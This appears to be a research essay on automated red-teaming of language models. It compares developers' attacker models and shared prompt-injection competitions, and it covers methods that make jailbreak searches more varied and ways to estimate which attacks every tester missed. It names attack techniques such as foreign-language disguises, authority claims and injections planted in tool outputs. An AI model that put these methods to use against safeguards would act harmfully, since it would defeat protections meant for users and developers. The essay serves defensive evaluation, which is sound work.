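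The attacker and the model also share a history. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models from GPT-5.2 onwards, according to the paper, or from GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, one of the models trained this way. If some kind of attack was rare in the training data of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, GPT-Red might seldom write it and GPT-5.6 might have had little practice resisting it. This is only a possibility, but testing with an attacker from another company would help rule it out.

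Some of GPT-Red's limits come from its rules. It can change only one tool response or a small set of files, so it doesn't search for attacks that depend on several planted texts. For jailbreaks, the checks reject anything that doesn't look like a plausible conversation, which would presumably exclude the strange strings that algorithms such as those in *Claudini* produce. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks.

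GPT-Red was only part of OpenAI's testing. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that human experts and external testers looked for gaps in its safeguards. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. These efforts make the overall evaluation more independent than the GPT-Red tests alone, but it's hard to say by how much without knowing which weaknesses each one found.

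### Weaknesses found from outside

Researchers outside OpenAI have already successfully attacked other versions of GPT-5.6. For example, Yin and colleagues' small attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra on 18.3% of single attempts. OpenAI's 0.05% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol and direct injections, whereas Yin and colleagues used planted text. The fairest comparison for the 18.3% is the result of under 4% in the competition's scenarios, which also used planted text.

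The difference between 18.3% and under 4% could arise even if GPT-Red has no blind spot. Terra may be less robust than the version OpenAI tested, and the scenarios Yin and colleagues used may be easier to attack. When Damianakis and Psounis ran Yin and colleagues' attacker against a Qwen model, it also relied heavily on claims of authority, which GPT-Red can write too. Running both attackers on the same version in the same scenarios would show whether the small one finds anything that GPT-Red misses.

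OpenAI has more information than it has published. When someone reports a jailbreak after release, OpenAI reproduces the attack, fixes the problem and tests again. If it recorded whether its own search had already found each reported weakness, those records would be some of the best available evidence of what its search misses. The reports would not be a random sample of all weaknesses, since people mostly look where they expect to find something and may sell what they find or keep it secret.

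### Google's attackers

Google has also used several automated attackers. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one that adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make success more likely. Another adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a published method for producing jailbreaks in ordinary language. Unlike the first, it uses only the target's replies. Because the two attackers work so differently, they should miss fairly different weaknesses. However, other developers can build their own tests from the published tree method, and Google's version may miss some of the same weaknesses as theirs.

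In a separate post about its Workspace products, Google says that human specialists also simulate attacks and that it looks for new kinds of attack through internal and external programmes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite this result.

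The restricted attacker broke 64 of every 100 scenarios and the general one broke 40. The general attacker therefore missed at least 24 scenarios that it could have broken with a technique available to it. An evaluator who ran only the general attacker would have concluded that the model resisted attack in 60% of scenarios, when it resisted a determined attacker in at most 36%.

The general attacker may have rarely used the technique, or abandoned it after a few failures. It may also have split its attempts among too many techniques. If it divided 150 attempts evenly among ten techniques, each would get only 15, and a technique that needs a lot of refinement could look useless. A log of how many attempts used each technique, and when, would help distinguish these explanations.

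According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google now rewards its attacker for finding new manipulation techniques rather than rewording old ones. This should help if the attacker misses techniques because it keeps defaulting to the same ones. If the problem is that it spreads its attempts too thinly across techniques, rewarding novelty could make this worse, unless the attacker also has time to develop each technique.

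### The attackers and attacks that developers share

Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplies tests to several developers. It runs the recurring prompt-injection competition whose first results Dziemian and colleagues reported, and it sells evaluations that use its own automated attacker, Shade. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both. Reflection develops open-weight models, and Beam is its first.

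| Developer | Its own tests | Connection to Gray Swan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Red, human testers, automatic jailbreak search | Partner in the competition; tests models on its scenarios and human attacks |
| Google | Several automated attackers, human specialists | Google DeepMind is a partner in the competition |
| Anthropic | Adaptive attacks on coding and computer use | Partner in the competition; Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker on Claude models |
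| Reflection | Fixed injections, a language model that acts as a malicious user | Commissioned Shade; Beam takes part in a related bug bounty |

The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes are also partners in the competition. It ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

Shade gets up to 200 attempts at each scenario. For jailbreaks, a language model usually grades the replies against a list of criteria. For prompt injections, Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents doing realistic work as coding or personal assistants. It replays each record up to the point where the agent reads outside content, inserts an injection that Shade wrote, and checks whether Beam's next turn carries out the attacker's goal.

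Individual attempts rarely worked against Beam. Shade found at least one working attack in fewer than half of the scenarios about biological and chemical weapons, but it did so in most of the scenarios in other areas, including prompt injection.

Reflection's own injection tests look much more reassuring. They used one fixed message posing as the user in two sets of tasks adapted from public benchmarks. The message succeeded 3.1% of the time in one set and 3.6% in the other. After Reflection added a short instruction telling Beam to ignore commands in tool outputs, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. Several other models scored 0% even without that instruction. These results aren't directly comparable with Shade's because the scenarios and software differed. Reflection also says its tests measure resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt.

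A similar gap appeared in Reflection's tests of harmful requests to agents. When the researchers stopped each agent at a fixed point and asked for an unsafe action, Beam and seven of the twelve other models never complied. When a language model played a malicious user over as many as 15 turns, Beam complied 14.5% of the time and the other models between 4.4% and 52.7%. The fixed test showed little difference between the models, and a developer who used only that test would have missed most of the problem.

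### Why developers share tests

The best reason to share a test is that it makes results comparable. Success rates from different companies' private tests may differ because of the model, the attacker, the scenarios or the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues could compare Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro because people attacked both in the same competition.

Sharing also lets a developer draw on more expertise than it could easily assemble. Hundreds of people enter the competition, and Gray Swan trains Shade partly on techniques attackers have used in its public arena. Reflection could commission a strong attacker for its first model without paying for a training run like GPT-Red's. An outside company also has less reason than the developer to stop searching early, although it still depends on developers for business.

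A shared test is usually more independent of the developer than the developer's own test, but it makes developers more likely to miss the same attacks. Suppose four companies each rely on one evaluation, and each evaluation misses 30% of the kinds of attack that work on all four companies' models. If the evaluations miss things independently, the chance that all four miss a given kind is less than 1% (0.3⁴). If the companies use the same evaluation, and it behaves the same way on each model, the chance is 30%. Someone who discovers one of the missed attacks could use it against every model.

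Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition and found that some work on many models, so it is useful for several developers to look for such attacks in different ways.

The human and automated tests in this network also overlap more than they appear to. Techniques from Gray Swan's arena go into Shade's training, and OpenAI uses attacks from Gray Swan's competition to check a model that it trained with GPT-Red. If people in the arena rarely try some kind of attack, Shade may not learn it and the recorded human attacks may not include it. The pool of attackers is also fairly small, since a few dozen entrants did most of the attacking in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. New rounds can bring in new people and techniques, which is an advantage over a fixed benchmark.

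Comparisons made with a shared attacker can also be unfair. Reflection warns that Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so comparisons between models need care. If Shade learned to exploit Claude's particular weaknesses, it might make Claude look worse than other models. The bias could go the other way if a developer used Shade's attacks for adversarial training, since its next model would be unusually good at resisting them. Replaying one agent's work on a different model can also cause unexpected behaviour. Training a second version of Shade on several companies' models would show how much the ranking depends on the models it trained against.

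Even if the ranking is sound, all the models could share a weakness that the test doesn't cover. A developer can use the shared test to compare models and a quite different attacker to look for weaknesses it missed.

### What the public reports leave out

Outsiders can't measure how much GPT-Red's misses overlap with Shade's or Google's. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that criminals can't use it. Wallace and colleagues print a small selection of its attacks and report strong diversity from reading its output, but they don't count techniques. Damianakis and Psounis complain that Google hasn't published the list of strategies it uses to judge whether an attack is new.

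The published rates also measure different things. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts, Google's survival rate allows 150 attempts per scenario, and Shade's break rate allows up to 200. A model could score very well on the first measure and poorly on the other two.

It is also hard to tell from the reports which attacks a model saw in training. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-5.6 on the competition's human attacks. If another developer did train on them, its model could get the same perfect score by recognising them. The matching scores would then be poor evidence that both models are robust.

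Developers have a good reason not to publish attacks that still work. They could instead list broad techniques and mark which evaluation found each one, which would show what each evaluation missed. If even that revealed too much, a government institute could privately run several companies' attackers on the same model and publish only how many weaknesses they all missed. The count would be based on weaknesses that other testers had confirmed.

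## Experiments on making attackers search more widely

Until developers share more about what their evaluations miss, each can at least make its own attackers search more widely. Two possible ways to do this, discussed above, are training against many defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and clearing an agent's context when it stalls. Researchers have also tried rewarding variety, reserving a place for each kind of attack, and supplying ideas from outside.

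### Rewards for being different

The simplest approach is to ask for variety. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, told a prompted attacker to make each attempt as different as possible from earlier ones, and then to try disguised variants of it. They thought refining failed attempts was a poor strategy because targets tended to go straight from a harmless answer to full compliance. On 200 harmful requests, their attacker succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87% of the time with an average of 55 model calls, compared with 30% and 226 calls for PAIR. So variety can help an attacker succeed, but these figures don't show how many techniques worked. The instructions also encouraged fiction, so the attempts could all have been stories, even if their plots were very different.

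According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Beutel and others at OpenAI had one model propose goals and trained a second to achieve them, rewarding the second both for success and for differing from past attempts.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward at NVIDIA. They first trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker without this reward. Their best attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on new goals, where a different judge scored the attacks. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. The researchers then added the reward, which was higher the further an attack's embedding was from those of a fixed set of attacks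 written by the untrained model.

In one setup, adding a reward for variety slightly lowered the attacker's success on familiar goals, raised it on new ones and made the attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the setup that had worked best without this reward, adding it made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The researchers gave success and variety equal weight and didn't have the computing power to try other weights, so a smaller reward for variety might have prevented the collapse.

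It is unclear whether the successful run led to new techniques. Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks and couldn't identify any new features. Their reward compares each attack with a fixed set, so an attacker could earn it by making all its attacks differ from that set in the same way. For example, if the untrained attacker tells stories to the soup chatbot, a trained one could earn the reward by writing only rhymes.

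### Telling a new method from a new goal

Embedding distance also depends much more on an attack's goal than on its strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write attacks that combined 50 harmful goals with strategies from two published lists. With one list and one embedding model, the average similarity was 0.72 between attacks that shared both goal and strategy, 0.65 between attacks that shared only the goal, and 0.35 between attacks that shared only the strategy. The other list and a second embedding model gave the same pattern.

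An attacker rewarded for the raw distance between its attacks can earn more by changing the subject than by changing its method. For example, a story and a rhyme about a cake recipe use different methods, but they count as similar because both are mostly about cake. Tava avoided this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request, but the shared subject still makes different methods look fairly similar.

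CoFiBreak's attacker writes a series of messages, which the target answers one at a time. The system rewards variety at two levels. At the coarse level, a judge labels each message with any of seven broad strategies it uses, and the attack earns

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ − 0.3 × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is strategy k's share of the labels in this attack, and qₖ is its average share across the effective attacks in the group. The first term is large for strategies that the group rarely uses. The second subtracts a little from attacks that mix strategies. If stories make up 80% of the group's strategy use and flattery 20%, an attack using only stories scores 0.22 and one using only flattery scores 1.61.

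At the fine level, the system removes the part of each attack's embedding that identifies the goal. It then rewards the attacker for attacks whose embeddings are far from the most similar attack in the group and from similar attacks earlier in training. This discourages the attacker from reusing one persona or format within a strategy.

Only attacks that already work fairly well can earn either reward. In a small test on 30 requests, dropping this condition raised the average distance between attacks from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut the success rate of single attempts from 67% to 41%. Unusual attacks are easy to write if they don't have to work. But the condition also means the attacker gets no bonus for exploring a kind of attack that hasn't worked yet.

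Song and colleagues compared CoFiBreak with SEMA, the strongest of the five attackers they tested it against. SEMA was built from the same Llama model and trained against the same target, but for success alone. They counted strategies using a separate list of 397 narrow ones. They then used rarefaction, a method from ecology, in which they shuffled each attacker's successes 80 times and averaged the number of distinct strategies among the first x, with x the same for both attackers. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

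This is good evidence that a reward can increase the number of techniques as well as embedding distance, because the two attackers are otherwise so similar. CoFiBreak's conversations contained slightly more strategies each (3.07 compared with 2.67), but the difference is too small to explain the result. The count doesn't measure methods alone, because some of the 397 entries describe what an attack asks for, such as where to buy something illegal.

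The variety reduced success only slightly. CoFiBreak and SEMA both succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests within ten attempts against the model they had trained on. Against GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak succeeded on more HarmBench requests than SEMA (35% versus 23%) but fewer requests from another benchmark, AdvBench (20% versus 27%). Roughly doubling the weight on variety lowered success within five attempts from 93% to 73% in the small test. A training run costs about $24 in fees for the judge and embeddings, plus computing.

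The researchers also tried the method on two Qwen2.5 models. The larger one succeeded on 78% of single attempts and the smaller one on 44%, but the larger one's attacks were less varied. Stronger attackers may therefore need a larger reward for variety.

The remaining bias comes mainly from the seven training strategies. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list can't include strategies that appear later. Broad categories can also hide gaps. If Finnish and secret codes both count as obfuscation, an attacker that already uses codes gets no extra reward at the coarse level for trying Finnish, though the fine reward might still favour it. Measured variety fell slightly when the researchers used 20 strategies, so a longer list isn't necessarily better.

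### Archives with a place for each kind of attack

Another way to preserve variety is to compare each attack only with others of the same kind, so that an excellent story doesn't displace a mediocre rhyme. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) does this with a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of categories and holds the best attack of that kind so far. A language model rewrites a stored attack to fit a chosen cell, and the new version replaces that cell's current attack if it works better.

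The method can also produce other kinds of test. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses it to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong, sorting them into a grid by topic, question word and length. The search, which rewrites earlier questions, filled 97% of the cells. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled fewer and left gaps particularly among short questions. Rewriting old examples can therefore widen a search if the system tells the model what kind of example to produce. AutoPI's attacker reached fewer techniques when it reworked a template without such instructions.

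*Rainbow Teaming* lists several limitations: its categories are fixed in advance, the grid limits how many attacks it can hold, and the search needs a lot of computing power. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) later trained separate attackers for different strategies.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of six strategies, six encodings and six lengths. The strategies came from earlier papers on jailbreaks, including the one that introduced PAIR. The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells and had mostly stopped filling new ones by the twentieth of 30 generations. Many of the empty cells may have been impossible to fill, because the attacks came from templates, and the choice of template and encoding largely determined an attack's length. The low coverage therefore doesn't necessarily mean the search was poor.

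A filled cell may not contain a working attack either, because the archive accepts the first attack that lands in an empty cell, even if the target refuses it. A simple judge, which looked for refusal phrases and was wrong on about 12% of a sample, rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses as ambiguous at best in every cell. The grid's encodings include Pig Latin but no foreign language, so even a full grid wouldn't show whether the soup chatbot gives out cake recipes in Finnish.

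In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) formed the categories during the search by grouping attacks with similar text. They compared two measures of similarity and two grouping rules, with ten runs of 2,000 attacks for each combination. The variety of the 50 best attacks fell in every case.

The number of groups predicted the score poorly. The median number of groups ranged from 2 to 89, and the combination with a median of two tied for the highest median score. Its grouping rule linked attacks in chains, so two unrelated attacks could land in the same group if enough intermediate attacks connected them. In a preliminary test on a fixed collection, 81% of the attacks that this combination grouped didn't match their group's topic, compared with 2% when the same rule used an embedding-based measure of similarity.

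The tidier groups aren't necessarily better for finding new techniques, since Shelar and Desell judged them by topic. As the CoFiBreak experiment showed, embeddings mostly reflect an attack's goal. Groups based on embeddings might therefore separate a story about cake from a story about bread, but put a story and a rhyme about cake together. Forming categories automatically removes the bias of a handwritten list but introduces the bias of the similarity measure. Each run with groups took 18 to 22 hours on one A100 chip.

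### Instructions built from outside material

Instructions can suggest techniques that an attacker model would rarely try on its own. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. On each turn, the system draws 500 random request-tactic pairs, and a small neural network chooses one. The attacker, Mixtral, then writes an attack that follows the tactic. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combined requests and tactics at random.

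The network estimates how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each pair from a bell curve centered on the estimate, with a width set by the uncertainty, and picks the pair with the highest score. Pairs unlike anything already tried have wide curves, so the system sometimes picks them over pairs that are known to work. A single setting widens or narrows the curves, which gives the user fairly direct control over how much the system explores.

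Zymet and colleagues compared three versions against Llama-3-70B, with 10,000 attacks each.

| How the system chose pairs | Attack success rate | Different requests that worked | Different tactics that worked | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.8% | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Network, wide curves | 15.5% | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Network, narrow curves | 45.0% | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

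The network did better than random choice with wide curves, and its successful attacks were not noticeably more alike. It succeeded far more often with narrow curves but kept returning to the same kinds of request. Each run took 100 to 120 GPU hours, about the same as random choice.

The tactic counts overstate the variety because many tactics are variations on the same idea. The researchers grouped the successful tactics from the version with wide curves into nine families. A single model wrote all the attacks, so its habits could still affect how it carried out each tactic.

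### Who wrote the list

All these lists direct the attacker to techniques it might otherwise neglect, but each has gaps that depend on where it came from.

| Study | List | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 20 disguises for each goal | A large Qwen model |
| Song and colleagues | Seven strategies | An earlier benchmark from the same group |
| Mitra | Six strategies | Earlier papers on jailbreaks |
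| Zymet and colleagues | 13,311 tactics | People on the internet |

Lists drawn from people's attacks will tend to underrepresent whatever people rarely try, such as attacks in other languages, which were rare in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Lists drawn from research papers probably overrepresent techniques that worked well enough to publish, often against older models.

A language model's list of disguises can be more useful than the attacks it writes. The Qwen model suggested using another language as a disguise, and Padmakumar and colleagues report that some attacks were written in other languages as a result. Suppose the grocer's attacker, which writes in Finnish once in 5,000 attempts, instead works evenly through 20 disguises, one of which is a foreign language. It will then use a foreign language ten times in 200 attempts, though that language may not be Finnish.

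One model wrote all of Padmakumar and colleagues' lists, and its instructions included three sample disguises for it to imitate. Developers who all ask the same model for a list may get lists that miss the same ideas. They could instead have several models and some people write lists separately, then test the ideas that appear on only one list.

### What another attacker adds

A developer with several attackers can count how many weaknesses each one finds that the others missed. Suppose attacker A finds 40 weaknesses in the soup chatbot. Attacker B finds 30, but A has already found 24 of them, so B adds only six. Attacker C finds 15, but A missed ten of them, so a developer already using A would gain more by adding C than by adding B.

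A developer could also decide which attacker to run next as the results come in. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a general method for this, which estimates each source's chance of producing something new. It uses an estimator that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

chance that the next attempt finds something new ≈ number of things found exactly once / number of attempts

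If an attacker has made 200 attempts and found six kinds of working attack exactly once each, its next attempt has about a 3% chance of finding another kind. If it has found each kind it has found so far many times, the estimated chance is zero, and the developer should probably switch to a different attacker.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many weaknesses two attackers missed. B found 24 of A's 40 weaknesses, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all weaknesses, its 30 finds imply a total of

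40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together, the attackers have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, which leaves four.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a weakness that A found than one that A missed. Suppose the chatbot has 100 weaknesses, and 50 of them involve foreign languages that neither attacker uses. Of the other 50, A finds 80% and B finds 60%, independently. The counts are again 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate is again 50, so the counts give no sign that the attackers have missed 54 weaknesses instead of four.

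More generally, if N is the true number of weaknesses, and a and b are the shares that the two attackers find on average, the estimate will be close to

N × ab / (ab + Cov)

where Cov is the covariance between their chances of finding each weakness. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. In the earlier example of two evaluations that each miss half the weaknesses 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, a and b are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.16. With 100 weaknesses, they find 59 between them and the estimate is 61, so the search looks almost complete when 41 weaknesses remain.

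If the two evaluations have opposite profiles, the covariance is −0.16. Together they find 91 of the 100 weaknesses, but the estimated total is 278. A developer who trusted these estimates would think the pair that found more weaknesses had done much worse. When attackers have similar habits, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

Other details can also distort it. If the developer fixes what A found before running B, there will be no overlap. If the attackers share a judge that can't recognise some successes, neither will record them. The overlap also depends on how finely the attacks are sorted, since two stories might count as one weakness or two.

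Software testers have used such estimates for some time. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on capture-recapture in software inspection. *STADS* (2018) applies ecological methods to fuzzing, treating new program behaviour like a new species. When a fuzzer has found no errors, *STADS* uses the Good-Turing estimator to set an upper limit on the remaining risk within the fuzzer's search space.

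That restriction matters a lot for attackers that mostly repeat the same kinds of attempts. If the grocer's attacker writes in Finnish once in 5,000 attempts, the estimator may correctly give a very low probability that the attacker's next attempt will find anything new, even though a Finnish customer could get a cake recipe with one message. The estimate helps the grocer decide whether to keep running the same attacker, but it doesn't measure how safe the chatbot is. It is also less reliable for a search loop, because the attempts aren't independent.

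Published tests of language-model attackers don't seem to estimate the strategies that all the attackers missed. Song and colleagues come fairly close with their rarefaction curves. The slope at the end of such a curve estimates how many new strategies the next successful attack would add. It equals the number of strategies seen exactly once divided by the number of successful attacks, which Song and colleagues could calculate from the data they already have.

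Damianakis and Psounis' results show how such an estimate might perform. PIMiner reached 22 techniques, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo reached 21 each, and together they reached 28. If their finds were independent and every technique were equally easy to find, the total N would satisfy

1 − 28/N = (1 − 22/N) × (1 − 21/N)²

The solution is about 28.4, which suggests that the three attackers had missed at most one technique. AutoPI's sweep then found six more.
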